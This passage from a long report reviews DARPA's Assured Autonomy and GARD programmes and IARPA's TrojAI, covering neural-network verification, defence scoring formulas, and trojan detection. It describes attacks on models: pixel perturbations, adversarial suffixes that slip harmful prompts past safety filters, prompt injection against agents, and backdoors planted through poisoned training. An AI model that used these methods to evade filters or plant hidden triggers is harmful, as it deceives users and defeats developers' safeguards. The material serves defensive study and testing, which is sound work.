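| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

A simplified version of the programme's own taxiing problem is now easy, since nine of the tools solved all 60 questions. A network's size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is large, but some of its questions let only a single pixel change, which makes them easier. The vision transformers are smaller than the taxiing network, but their calculations are harder to enclose between straight lines, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these questions, had removed the easiest ones. One tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. That result is hard to trust because the set contained almost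 no questions with known violations, which could have exposed a false proof, and the same tool gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere.

### Two obstacles with language models

The first obstacle is scale. Language models are also transformers, but they are far larger than the ones in the competition. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a test on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The method checked whether the model's next token would stay the same under any very small change to the numbers that represent the prompt. It succeeded for 54% of 50 samples with one safety margin and for 40% with a stricter one. The researchers chose the stricter margin because it removed the false guarantees they had found by sampling, so these results are not strict proofs. They also cover only a single token from a 2019 model, and by 2022 companies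 were training models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

The second obstacle is that a proof needs a precise statement of what counts as correct, which faster verifiers would not provide. For the taxiing aircraft, that statement can be as simple as |p| ≤ 2, meaning that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the line. Nobody has a comparable formula for "gives sound medical advice" or "does not help with a crime".

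Researchers can instead verify a small classifier that works on a language model's output, as in the competition's one set of questions about text. The set concerns safety risks in chatbots, such as failing to recognise that a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each one into 30 numbers. They drew a box around the resulting points and asked whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere inside it. The best tools answered all 1,080 questions, proving that the label was always right in 418 cases and finding a violation in 662. These results are precise, but they cover only the classifier, which has some 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produced the numbers. A new wording of the sentence may also fall outside the box.

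Developers can enforce an exact rule for an agent, such as "never send email outside the company", with a monitor outside the model, without proving anything about the model. A similar approach stopped the taxiing aircraft when its camera failed. The UK's later Safeguarded AI programme includes work on writing precise requirements for harder tasks.

### Whether the goal changed

DARPA does not appear to have rewritten the goal. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* (2017), the notice for the formal announcement, records an amendment ten days after publication, but it only clarified how bidders could submit proposals. The budget request of 2019 refers to guaranteeing safety in "uncertain environments", where Neema's briefing had "adversarial environments". The difference may be loose wording rather than a decision to drop deliberate attacks from the goal, since an undated DARPA slide in *Supply Chain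 Dilemmas* keeps "adversarial". In May 2022, DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a summary by the Pentagon's operational testing office, repeated the goal from DARPA's web page almost word for word, although the programme had a new lead, William Martin.

The follow-on programme did not extend the goal to language models either. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) invited proposals for systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. DARPA thought the trend towards very large models was unsustainable because of the computing power and data they need. Military users often have little of either, and they need systems they can audit.

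Assured Autonomy's goal therefore expired in the sense used here, meaning that it ended as first written. It is harder to say whether the programme achieved it. The ANSR announcement credits the programme with verification tools, monitors, recovery strategies and a framework for assurance cases, but neither the announcement nor DARPA's account of Phase 1 gives a figure for any of Neema's four measures. The announcement also describes two remaining weaknesses. Developers could find defects in a learned component but could repair them only by retraining, which might not work. And if a monitor keeps triggering the fallback, the machine stays safe but doesn't complete its mission.

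Neither weakness is related to language models, which supports the view that their arrival left the programme's original problem in place, since aircraft and vehicles still rely on small learned components. Collins Aerospace, for example, supplied the competition with networks of 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. When DARPA announced SABER in 2025, it focused on models that interpret data rather than generate it, because it expected near-term military systems to use such models widely.

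I find this view mostly convincing for a programme about vehicles.

The programme's main shortfall, that its verification methods could not handle large networks, was there from the beginning. Even TaxiNet, a modest network by 2017 standards, was too large to verify until researchers reduced each input image to 128 numbers.

### What later verification work took from it

The programme's most visible legacy is a research community. A summary of the programme, *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, lists the verification competition among its results, along with workshops and a public collection of tools. The competition has run every year since 2020. It had eight teams in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and 13 tools in 2026. DARPA cannot take all the credit, since the US Air Force,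 the National Science Foundation and the German Research Foundation also supported the organisers' research. But ANSR was among the funders in 2026, and Vanderbilt University, which had worked on the undersea vehicle, came fifth with its tool NNV.

Researchers also continued to use the taxiing problem after the programme ended. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) had already used a family of small networks called TinyTaxiNet as test cases, and the competition's taxiing questions use the joined network of Katz and colleagues.

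Language models have meanwhile become useful for building verifiers. Over two months, two researchers had Claude Code write Vibecheck, the tool that came a close second in 2026.

Verifiers are software and can be wrong, which matters if an assurance case relies on them. Eight of the 13 tools in the main part of the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require every tool to produce a proof of each property it claims to have verified.

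## DARPA's GARD programme and its numerical robustness targets

GARD, which DARPA announced in February 2019, dealt with deliberate attempts to make machines fail, whereas Assured Autonomy had dealt mostly with unintended failures. GARD also set numerical targets for every phase, with formulas for calculating them. XAI had no such targets, and Neema had offered them only as an illustration.

### The plan of February 2019

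At the launch of GARD, DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign. A person could still read it easily, but a self-driving car's software misclassified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

A sticker on a sign changes a small part of the picture a lot, but an attacker with access to the digital picture can instead change every pixel very slightly. The small effects add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the attacker moves each one by 8/255, or about 0.031, in whichever direction lowers the score of the right label, and that the score falls by an average of 0.001 per unit of change. The score then drops by 150,528 × 0.031 × 0.001, or about 4.7, which can easily give another label the highest score. Anyone who has the network's parameters can calculate the right direction for all the pixels at once, and attackers usually repeat the calculation over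 many small steps.

The leading defence in 2019 was adversarial training. Before each adjustment of the network, the computer searches for the most damaging permitted alteration of each training picture, and the network then learns from the altered pictures. In symbols, the developer looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average, over all training pictures, of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all alterations with |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

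where x is the picture, y its label, δ the alteration, ε the limit on each pixel value and L the size of the network's error. DARPA thought this promising but slow to train. It wanted defences against broad classes of attack, and it excluded research that dealt only with specific ones. It also wanted a theory of why networks are vulnerable, and realistic tests.

Every team developing defences had to work on still images and on audio, video or both. Text was optional, as were infrared and lidar. The programme covered attacks that alter the input to a finished system and attacks that poison its training data. It considered attackers who knew everything about the system, could only send it queries, or knew almost nothing about it. DARPA excluded data theft, attacks on privacy, and methods that detect an attack without otherwise defending against it.

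The programme relied entirely on published attacks. DARPA did not let teams invent new ones to advance their own research, and it expected the testers to add attacks to the testbed as other researchers published them. This gave GARD a way to keep up with attackers during its 48 months. The announcement describes no similar procedure for adding a new kind of model.

### Two scores for a defence

The scores compare four accuracies on the same task:

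- N is the accuracy with no attack and no defence.
- P is the accuracy under attack with no defence.
- B is the accuracy under attack with a standard defence, such as adversarial training.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the team's new defence.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence wins back:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P).

The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) divides the gain from the new defence by the gain from the standard one:

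DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P).

A team had to exceed the targets for both scores in its phase. The DFOM target was the same for every kind of input:

| Phase | DFOM | DIBD for images | DIBD for sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

Suppose an image classifier is right 90% of the time, an attack reduces this to 10%, the standard defence brings it back to 40% and the new defence to 74%. So N = 0.90, P = 0.10, B = 0.40 and M = 0.74, which gives

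DFOM = 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80 and DIBD = 0.64 / 0.30 = 2.13.

The new defence passes phase 2.

DARPA planned to weigh the targets against other measures, such as the amount of computation required, rather than treat them as strict pass marks. A defence could reach its target and still be too slow to use. DARPA also wanted the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the results, which vary with the sample of inputs. Taken literally, this would let a team pass if one sample in ten reached the target, though DARPA probably meant nine in ten.

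### Why a perfect defence could miss the target

A defence rarely makes a system more accurate under attack than it was before anyone attacked it, so M is normally no higher than N and DFOM is at most 1. Write r for the share of the lost accuracy that the standard defence recovers, r = (B − P) / (N − P). Dividing one score by the other gives

DIBD = DFOM / r, which is at most 1 / r.

A DIBD above 3 is therefore possible only if the standard defence recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, and a DIBD above 100 only if it recovers less than 1%. In the example, the standard defence recovers 0.30 of the 0.80 lost, or 37.5%. Even a new defence that recovered all the lost accuracy (M = 0.90) would score 2.67 and fail phase 3. To score 3, it would need 100% accuracy on a task where the classifier's accuracy is 90% without any attack.

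Success in the last phase thus depended partly on how poorly the standard defence performed, which no team could control. The planners may have chosen 100 for sound and video because they had so few results for comparison. According to the announcement, nobody had published a physical attack on audio or a defence against one. But a relative target, which IARPA also used in TrojAI, changes with the baseline. Modest progress in ordinary video defences would have made 100 unattainable.

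Public results from Armory, the programme's test software, show how the formulas behave on real data. The table uses figures from Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)* and *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*. The video figures measure how much the tracker's box around a pedestrian overlaps with the correct box. The image figures are a standard score for finding and labelling objects. Both run from 0 to 1.

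| Test | N | P | B | Highest possible DIBD | Phase 3 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video tracking, development data | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 8.2 | 100 |
| Video tracking, test data | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 18.5 | 100 |
| Overhead images, 75-pixel patch, Masked PGD attack | 0.284 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 9.3 | 3 |
| Overhead images, 75-pixel patch, Robust DPatch attack | 0.284 | 0.184 | 0.146 | none, as B is below P | 3 |
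| Simulated street scenes, development data | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.66 | none, as B is below P | 3 |

On these figures, even a perfect defence could not have reached the video target. The 18.5 is imprecise because of rounding, but the true ceiling cannot be much above 37. For overhead images, the standard defence did worse than no defence in four of six tests. In those four tests, B − P is negative, so a new defence that helps gets a negative score.

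The street scenes also show a difficulty with DFOM. The attack was weak, lowering the score only from 0.76 to 0.68, and a DFOM above 0.95 would require a score above 0.756. Most defences reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. The standard defence lowered the score on unattacked street scenes to 0.72, so a new defence with the same reduction would have fallen short of 0.756 even if it had blocked the attack completely.

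These baselines used JPEG or video compression as the standard defence. Compression discards fine detail, which can remove slight changes to pixels but does little about a large patch. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the stronger attack used patches designed to make a detector report a chosen object, and it succeeded 99% of the time with or without compression. DARPA had suggested adversarial training as the baseline, and the official evaluations may have used it. If it recovered more accuracy than compression did, the highest possible DIBD would have been lower still.

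### What DARPA reported against the targets

DARPA does not appear to have published DFOM or DIBD scores for any phase of the programme. Its web page *GARD* gives no measurements, but lists outputs including Armory, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, APRICOT (a set of photographs of printed patches), and training material from Google. Turek, the former XAI manager, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses", according to the transcript in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). This description compares the defences with others, and even the best available defence may fail often.

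Bruce Draper, who managed GARD for most of the programme, said in Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* in 2023 that the practice of defending AI was ahead of the theory. Cryptographers can calculate how much security a longer key provides, but he said researchers had nothing equivalent for neural networks. The 2019 announcement had listed a theoretical foundation as GARD's first objective, and about a year before the programme ended, Draper said there was still "a long way to go".

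Draper hoped that developers would share a common set of tools, so that they could adopt each new defence quickly after a new attack appeared. This aim is sensible and much more modest than the guarantee in the programme's name. He did not expect anyone to find one defence that would work for ever, and DARPA (2021) had already described how developers often expect a defence to hold against many attacks and then find that a minor variation defeats it.

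### The later tests compared with the plan

Armory's *Scenarios* describes the public tests, and its configuration files cover six rounds of evaluation. They follow the 2019 plan fairly closely.

| What DARPA planned | What the public tests contain |
|---|---|
| Classifying images, finding objects in them and identifying speakers | All three, plus recognising actions in video |
| Several sensors, then different kinds of sensor together | Radar with optical satellite images (2021); colour with depth images of simulated streets (2022) |
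| Poisoned training data and backdoors | Several poisoning attacks, on traffic signs, speech commands and other data |
| At least one physical test in each phase | Photographs of printed patches; patches that software inserts into photographs or simulated scenes |
| Speech to text with a limited vocabulary | General speech recognition (2022) |
| Defences that actively gather data or adapt | No separate test |
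| Text, if a team chose it | No test |

The testers simulated most of the physical attacks because a serious attacker designs a new patch for each defence, and printing and photographing every patch would take a long time. They used scenes containing a green screen and recorded the lighting, so that software could insert any patch and make it look much as it would if printed.

The speech recognition tests were the closest to language. In one version, the attacker tries to make the transcript contradict the speaker while changing few words. If "do not turn left" becomes "do now turn left", only one word in four is wrong. A count of wrong words would understate this error, so the testers also measured whether the transcript's meaning agreed with the original.

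The speech test also included HuBERT Large, a model pre-trained on unlabelled recordings and the closest to a foundation model in the public tests. Release notes for version 0.18 of the software, from about 2023, still concern object detection and poisoning, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*.

### How language models entered the work

Language models entered the programme through the research of individual teams. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (January 2023) acknowledges GARD among several funders, as does its follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). A watermark here is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that lets software recognise the text as machine-written. This has little to do with GARD's stated problem, which is people tricking a model through its input.

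*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), which also acknowledges GARD, is much closer to the programme's aims. It concerns a safety filter, a model that labels each prompt harmful or safe before the chatbot answers. An attacker takes a harmful prompt and adds a string of odd-looking tokens that make the filter label it safe. The researchers' defence, erase-and-check, works as follows:

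1. The filter checks the whole prompt.
2. The software erases the last token and the filter checks what remains. It then does the same with the last two tokens erased, and so on up to a chosen number d.
3. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the software rejects the prompt.

If the attacker added at most d tokens at the end, one of the versions is the original harmful prompt. The method therefore still catches any harmful prompt that the filter would have caught without the attack. With Llama 2 as the filter, the method detects 92% of harmful prompts, and the attacker's choice of tokens cannot lower this figure.

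With d = 20, the filter runs 21 times. An attacker who can scatter tokens through the prompt is much harder to defend against, because erasing up to three tokens from a 100-token prompt produces up to 166,750 shortened versions to check. More checks also mean more false alarms on safe prompts. The researchers therefore tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions, which gives up the guarantee. Adding 20 tokens got every harmful prompt past a small filter when nothing was erased, but the same filter caught more than 90% of them with the random checks.

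Rando and colleagues said researchers could construct bounded problems of this kind for language models. The problem has an exact limit on the attack and a classifier to defend, much as in GARD's image work. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request.

The managers' statements don't suggest that language models became a target of the evaluations. Hava Siegelmann, the contact for the 2019 announcement, had left before the research began, and Draper took over. In 2023 Draper mentioned ChatGPT as a sign of how powerful AI had become, but the attack he worried about was on self-driving cars. He also distinguished GARD's problem, in which an adversary makes a system malfunction, from OpenAI's concern about how people might use a system that works correctly. Tricking a chatbot into giving forbidden instructions doesn't fit either description neatly, because the attacker manipulates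 the input to get a competent answer.

In March 2024 Turek explained GARD using noise in sensor data and stickers on objects as examples. He also discussed language models at length in that conversation, but in connection with other work, such as a DARPA competition to find flaws in software. The Washington Times (2023) reported that DARPA had funded work on bypassing chatbots' safeguards, but did not name GARD as the source.

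DARPA narrowed GARD's goal, in the sense used here, because the public tests covered only images, video and sound. The rule about published attacks partly excuses this. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) explains that people at first had to find attacks on chatbots largely by trial and error, because searching automatically through text is hard. An effective automated method appeared only in 2023, the year GARD's planned 48 months ended. But researchers had published attacks on text classifiers by 2018, so GARD could have tested text much earlier.

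### The handover of 2024

Intel (2020) announced in April 2020 that it would lead one of the teams, with the Georgia Institute of Technology, for four years. That suggests the work started somewhat later than the planned December 2019, and it fits Draper's statement that funding would end in 2024. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 fiscal year and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

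In March 2024 Turek said that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which the Pentagon formed in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. Draper was due to have returned to university work by then, and ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) quoted another manager, Alvaro Velasquez, on the programme's aims.

Turek did not say which tools the office had received or how well they had performed. DARPA had excluded military datasets from GARD, so the office would have to adapt the tools to its own systems and test them again. Draper expected IBM and the contractor Two Six Technologies to keep developing the public versions.

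Testing remained a weak point. DARPA (2025) acknowledged to bidders for SABER that no US defence organisation had proper guidelines for certifying teams that attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA has also funded a project by the University of Maryland and New York University to develop benchmarks for the robustness of language models, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*.

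### Adversarial robustness in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers have become steadily more robust on standard benchmarks, but they remain weak when the attacker can choose among several types of alteration. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews a 2023 study of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could pick the most damaging option. In Talluri's own tests of leading models, worst-case robustness was 23.5 percentage points below the average. Defence against broad classes of attack, which DARPA asked for in 2019, therefore remains unsolved.

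Researchers also continue to overestimate their defences. Some defences disrupt the calculation that tells an attacker which way to move each pixel, so the network looks robust until someone calculates the direction differently. When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models in 2020, they found lower robustness than reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. More recently, according to Talluri, a family of defences that use an image generator to clean the picture failed when researchers calculated the direction correctly. A poorly designed attack makes M too high, which inflates both scores in targets like GARD's.

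With language models, some simple defences at first worked better than experience with images had suggested. Jain and colleagues tested a filter that rejects prompts containing improbable text. It calculates

−(1/n) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

the average surprise of the prompt's n tokens to a language model, and rejects the prompt if the result is above a threshold. The automated attack succeeded 79% of the time against the chatbot Vicuna, but its added tokens were gibberish, and the filter caught every one of these prompts. When the researchers made the attack search for fluent text as well, it lost most of its power. The filter's main drawback was that it also rejected nearly one in ten ordinary prompts in its stricter form.

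Jain and colleagues attributed the result to the difficulty of searching through text. An attacker can adjust a pixel value slightly in a helpful direction, but can only swap a token for another token. The attack needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images, so they proposed limiting a test attacker's computing budget rather than the size of the change, since the size matters little when nobody inspects the prompt.

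Attackers have since become more efficient. Talluri lists later methods, including an improved version of the same attack that succeeded almost every time and another method that raised the success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%.

Attackers can also target agents through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. *CausalArmor* (2026) reports a test in which the attacker could follow the conversation between user and agent and alter the database the agent relied on. Against an undefended agent using Gemini 3 Pro, 88.9% of attacks succeeded. A classifier that screened the agent's inputs reduced successful attacks, but it also blocked so much harmless material that the agent became much less useful. Neither of GARD's two scores directly measures this loss of usefulness, because both use the new defence's accuracy only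 under attack.

*WARD* (2026) describes a guard model for agents that browse the web. Its developers first trained the guard on a fixed collection of attacks. Because they expected real attackers to watch how it behaves and rewrite their prompts, they then had an attacking model write new injections against the current guard, trained the guard on the plausible ones that got through, and repeated the process. This is again adversarial training, but with written prompts instead of altered pixels. A GARD team might not have been able to use this method, because DARPA's rules kept teams from developing new attacks for their own research.

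## IARPA's TrojAI programme before language models

IARPA's TrojAI programme dealt with attackers who plant hidden behaviour in a model before it reaches its user, whereas many of GARD's tests involved attackers who alter the input to a finished system.

### A stop sign with a yellow square

The planners used a stop sign to explain the threat in the May 2019 announcement, which the U.S. Army Research Office issued. A developer trains a network to recognise traffic signs, and an attacker slips a few pictures into the training data. These show stop signs with a yellow square, each labelled "speed limit sign". The network learns to recognise ordinary stop signs correctly but to classify those with a yellow square as speed limit signs. Ordinary tests don't reveal this, because the test pictures contain no yellow squares. The attacker can later put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign, and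 a self-driving car that uses the network will drive past it without stopping.

The hidden behaviour is a trojan, or backdoor, and the yellow square is its trigger. The best triggers are rare in normal use but easy for the attacker to produce at the right moment. The programme's web page, IARPA's *TrojAI*, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

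The planners thought it impractical to defend against trojans by checking the training data, because datasets had become too large to check and often came from the public. Many developers also adapt a model they find online, and a trojan can survive the adaptation. IARPA therefore assumed that the user had the finished model but no access to its training data. The detection software had to run without human help, a clean copy of the model for comparison or information about how the attacker had inserted the trojan.

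### The plan of May 2019

IARPA planned two years of work by several organisations, which were to cooperate as one team and publish their code. It expected to fund eight to ten senior researchers, each spending a fifth of their time on the programme, plus 16 to 20 students and postdocs a year.

In the first stage, the models would sort small images into five classes, and half of the models would contain trojans. The testers would publish about 1,000 models, with labels showing which had trojans, and keep 100 hidden. Each trigger would be a single-colour polygon with at most 12 sides, covering 2% to 25% of the object. The software would receive each hidden model with 100 clean images per class, and would have to return the probability that the model contained a trojan.

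The software had 24 hours to check all the hidden models on a machine with ten processor cores, 128 gigabytes of memory and one Tesla V100 graphics processor. That left about 15 minutes per model, which was not enough time to try every possible trigger.

The measure was the log score. If p is the software's probability and y is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, the penalty is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

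Suppose the software gives a trojaned model a 0.8 probability of being trojaned and a clean model 0.3. The penalties are −ln 0.8 = 0.223 and −ln 0.7 = 0.357, which average 0.290. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.693, and perfect predictions would score zero.

The goal of every stage was to halve the gap between the score for guessing and a perfect score. With half the models trojaned, that meant a score of 0.347 or less, so the forecasts in the example pass. The target is fairly demanding, since software that was equally confident about every model would have to be right about 89% of the time (−0.89 ln 0.89 − 0.11 ln 0.11 = 0.347). Confident mistakes worsen the score considerably. Giving a clean model a 0.99 probability of being trojaned scores 4.6 for that model, which adds 0.046 to the average over 100 models.

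Once the team reached the target, the testers could start a harder stage, and the same rule would produce a new target. If only 2% of the models had trojans, for instance, someone who knew only that percentage would score 0.098, so the target would be 0.049. The planners gave six example stages but left the details of the later ones open, and said there could be anywhere from one stage to a large number. This rolling goal made it easier to keep up with the field than GARD's fixed targets did, but it also meant that nobody could say in 2019 what the team should have achieved by the end of the second year.

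### From street signs to Lavaworld

The first round, in June 2020, followed the plan closely. The testers generated pictures of invented street signs in front of real street scenes and trained networks of three designs on them. NIST, the US standards institute that ran the tests, lists the designs in its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* as Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and ResNet50. According to a NIST notice, a software bug left four models labelled "poisoned" although they had no trigger, and two of them were in the hidden test set. If software correctly gave those two a 0.1 probability of being poisoned, its average score would have been worse by 0.046. The bug did not affect the holdout set, a second hidden set that the testers kept for checking the best entries.

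TrojAI had run three more image rounds by February 2021. Reese and colleagues describe how the testers varied the triggers over the programme. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. Others were photo filters that tinted the whole picture, which defeats software that looks for a small patch. A single model could have up to four triggers.

In 2021 the testers moved on to text. The models classified passages as positive or negative, labelled names, or answered questions by picking out words from a given text. Triggers were words or short phrases. The outputs were still fixed labels or words from the text, so testers could count errors much as they had with images.

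The programme added object detectors in 2022. One trigger made a detector miss one zebra in a picture but still find the others. The December 2022 round used small networks that identify malicious PDF files from 135 numbers describing each file, and a November 2023 round did much the same for Android apps.

The Lavaworld round of July 2023 used the small grid-crossing agents. The testers planted a trojan by altering the numbers in the agent's view during some of its training and rewarding it for walking into lava when they did. The trained agent normally headed for the goal, but walked into lava when it saw altered numbers. Because an attacker would have to tamper with the agent's sensors to use this trigger, the testers tried a more realistic one in August. It was a cross of five lava squares, in a version of the grid where lava appears at random and such a cross can occur by chance.

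The table compares the example stages of 2019 with the rounds up to the end of 2023.

| Example stage in the announcement | What the testers did |
|---|---|
| 1. Images, five classes, half the models trojaned | Almost exactly this, in June 2020 |
| 2. Images, 2% trojaned | Apparently no such round |
| 3. Images, with only three public models, all clean | Fewer public models than at first, but never below 48 |
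| 4. Images, ten classes | Some classifiers with more than 15 classes by September 2022 |
| 5. Sound, 2% trojaned | No round |
| 6. Text classification, 2% trojaned | Text classification from March 2021, apparently without the 2% |

The planners had mentioned question answering and game playing only as possibilities if classification as a whole was solved. The testers covered both and added object detection and security software, so the open plan worked well in that respect.

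The missing 2% stages are a more serious gap. Roughly half of the 19,264 models that the testers produced over the programme had trojans, and a real buyer would presumably encounter a much smaller share. If 20 of 1,000 models are trojaned, software that catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

### Weight analysis

The performers developed two main ways to find trojans. Weight analysis looks for traces that the planting of a trojan leaves in a model's parameters, most of which are called weights. The version from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), one of the lead organisations, works as follows:

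1. The software summarises the weights in each layer of a model by their smallest and largest values, their average, their spread and similar statistics.
2. It repeats this for all the public models, whose labels show which have trojans.
3. It trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart by these summaries.
4. It calculates the same summaries for a hidden model, and the classifier returns a probability.

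The software does not need to run the model on any picture or text, but it must account for a network's internal units having no natural order. Swapping two units, together with their connections, moves many weights but leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Averages and similar statistics of the weights also stay the same.

A method from the University of California, San Diego shows why there are traces to find. In many image classifiers, the last layer gives each class a score by multiplying a list of features, none of them negative, by that class's weights and adding up the results. If a trigger has to push pictures of every kind into one class, that class tends to acquire unusually large positive weights. The software therefore adds up the weights for each class and looks for an outlier. In an invented example, the sums for five classes are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 5.0. A standard test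 for outliers divides the gap between the largest sum and its neighbour by the whole range:

(5.0 − 2.4) / (5.0 − 2.0) = 0.87.

With five values, a result above about 0.71 is unlikely to be due to chance, so the fifth class is suspect. This method works for a trigger that affects every class, but less well for one that affects a single class.

ICSI's method did very well on Lavaworld, with a log score of 0.09 and a ROC-AUC of 0.99, meaning that it gave a random trojaned agent a higher probability of being trojaned than a random clean one 99% of the time. It judged all the agents in about ten minutes. On the much larger object detectors of February 2023, the same approach had a log score of 0.64, barely better than guessing. ICSI's explanation is that a large network can spread a trojan over many tiny changes, whereas a small one needs a few conspicuous changes. In a test with one dataset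 and one type of trigger, the method's accuracy did fall as the models grew. But larger models also differ in design and need more examples to train the classifier, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. For an image classifier, the basic method has these steps:

1. The software takes some clean pictures of one class, such as stop signs, and picks a possible target class, such as speed limit signs.
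2. It creates a pattern t and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. A picture x becomes x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t, with ⊙ as in the RISE formula.
3. It calculates how to change t and m so that the network is more likely to give the target label to all the altered pictures, and makes a small change in that direction. A penalty for size keeps the mask small.
4. After many such changes, it checks the result. If a small patch turns nearly every stop sign into a speed limit sign, the model probably has a trojan. If only a large patch works, it is probably clean.

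The attacker's classes are unknown, so the software may have to repeat this for every ordered pair of classes. There are 20 pairs for five classes and 2,450 for 50. Purdue University's K-Arm works on all the possible targets a little at a time, with most of its effort going to those where the patch is shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier methods. SRI added a preference for patches in one piece, since a real trigger is more likely to be a compact shape than scattered dots.

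In the image round of February 2021, Purdue's trigger inversion had a log score of 0.32 and a ROC-AUC of 0.90, and SRI's had 0.34 and 0.93. The first entry from Purdue's joint team did poorly. The team's next three did very well on the public models but poorly on the hidden ones, a sign that the software had learned quirks of the public set. The fifth did less well on the public models but reached the target on the hidden ones.

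For text, Purdue's PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It can adjust these probabilities gradually, unlike the words themselves. It then takes the most likely words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. PICCOLO came first in two of the 2021 text rounds.

Object detectors were also difficult to scan, because they consider many overlapping boxes in each picture, which multiplies the possible combinations. In the 2022 round the teams had ten minutes per model, while older scanners needed about 50 hours. Purdue cut the time to a few minutes by concentrating on the boxes that responded most strongly.

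SRI had the lowest log score for trigger inversion on Lavaworld, 0.11, with a ROC-AUC that rounds to 1.00. Its method measures how much a slight change to each number in the agent's view would change the agent's preference for each move. Reese and colleagues list it under trigger inversion, although it doesn't reconstruct a trigger. In one example, seeing lava made a clean agent less inclined to move into it but had no such effect on a trojaned agent. A separate classifier learned to recognise this difference from the public agents. It also reached a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on the random lava grids without adjustment.

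### False alarms and natural trojans

A patch sometimes changes a network's answer even when nobody has planted a trojan. GARD dealt with such weaknesses. Trigger inversion also finds them, so the planners expected false alarms. They wanted the testers to train the models against these weaknesses where possible, and to use triggers that were fairly large and worked from different angles. For the December 2020 round, Kulp-McDowall, a technical adviser to the programme, announced that the testers had varied the settings of this training to see how it affected detection.

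False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Often the software had flagged a network that was simply bad at recognising one class, so the testers tried to make all the networks accurate and the performers wrote filters to remove such cases.

Purdue's Ex-Ray is one of these filters. For two classes, say stop signs and give-way signs, it finds the smallest set of internal features that, when swapped between clean pictures of the two, also swaps the network's answers. The network normally uses these features to tell the signs apart. Ex-Ray then checks which features the suspicious patch changes. If they are largely the same ones, the patch just makes a stop sign look like a give-way sign, and Ex-Ray dismisses the alarm. Adding Ex-Ray improved one existing scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41%.

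Reese and colleagues call weaknesses that arise in ordinary training "natural trojans". A network that has only seen cows on grass, for instance, may use the grass to recognise them. The programme had to count an alarm about such a weakness as an error, because it was testing whether someone had tampered with the model. The distinction matters less to the user, since an attacker who discovers a natural trojan can exploit it like a planted one.

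### The extension of 2022

In 2022 IARPA extended the programme into a second phase, in which teams were to detect trojans in more kinds of AI and also remove them. Removal had not been part of the 2019 plan. The argument for adding it was that large models are expensive, so a user who finds a trojan would rather repair the model than throw it away.

The testers needed a new measure, because software can remove any trojan by ruining the model. They called it fidelity:

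fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × (C₁ / C₀).

Here A is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the trigger works, and C is the accuracy on clean inputs. Both are measured before (0) and after (1) the repair. If a repair reduces the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and the accuracy from 95% to 90%, fidelity is 0.80 × 0.947, or 0.76.

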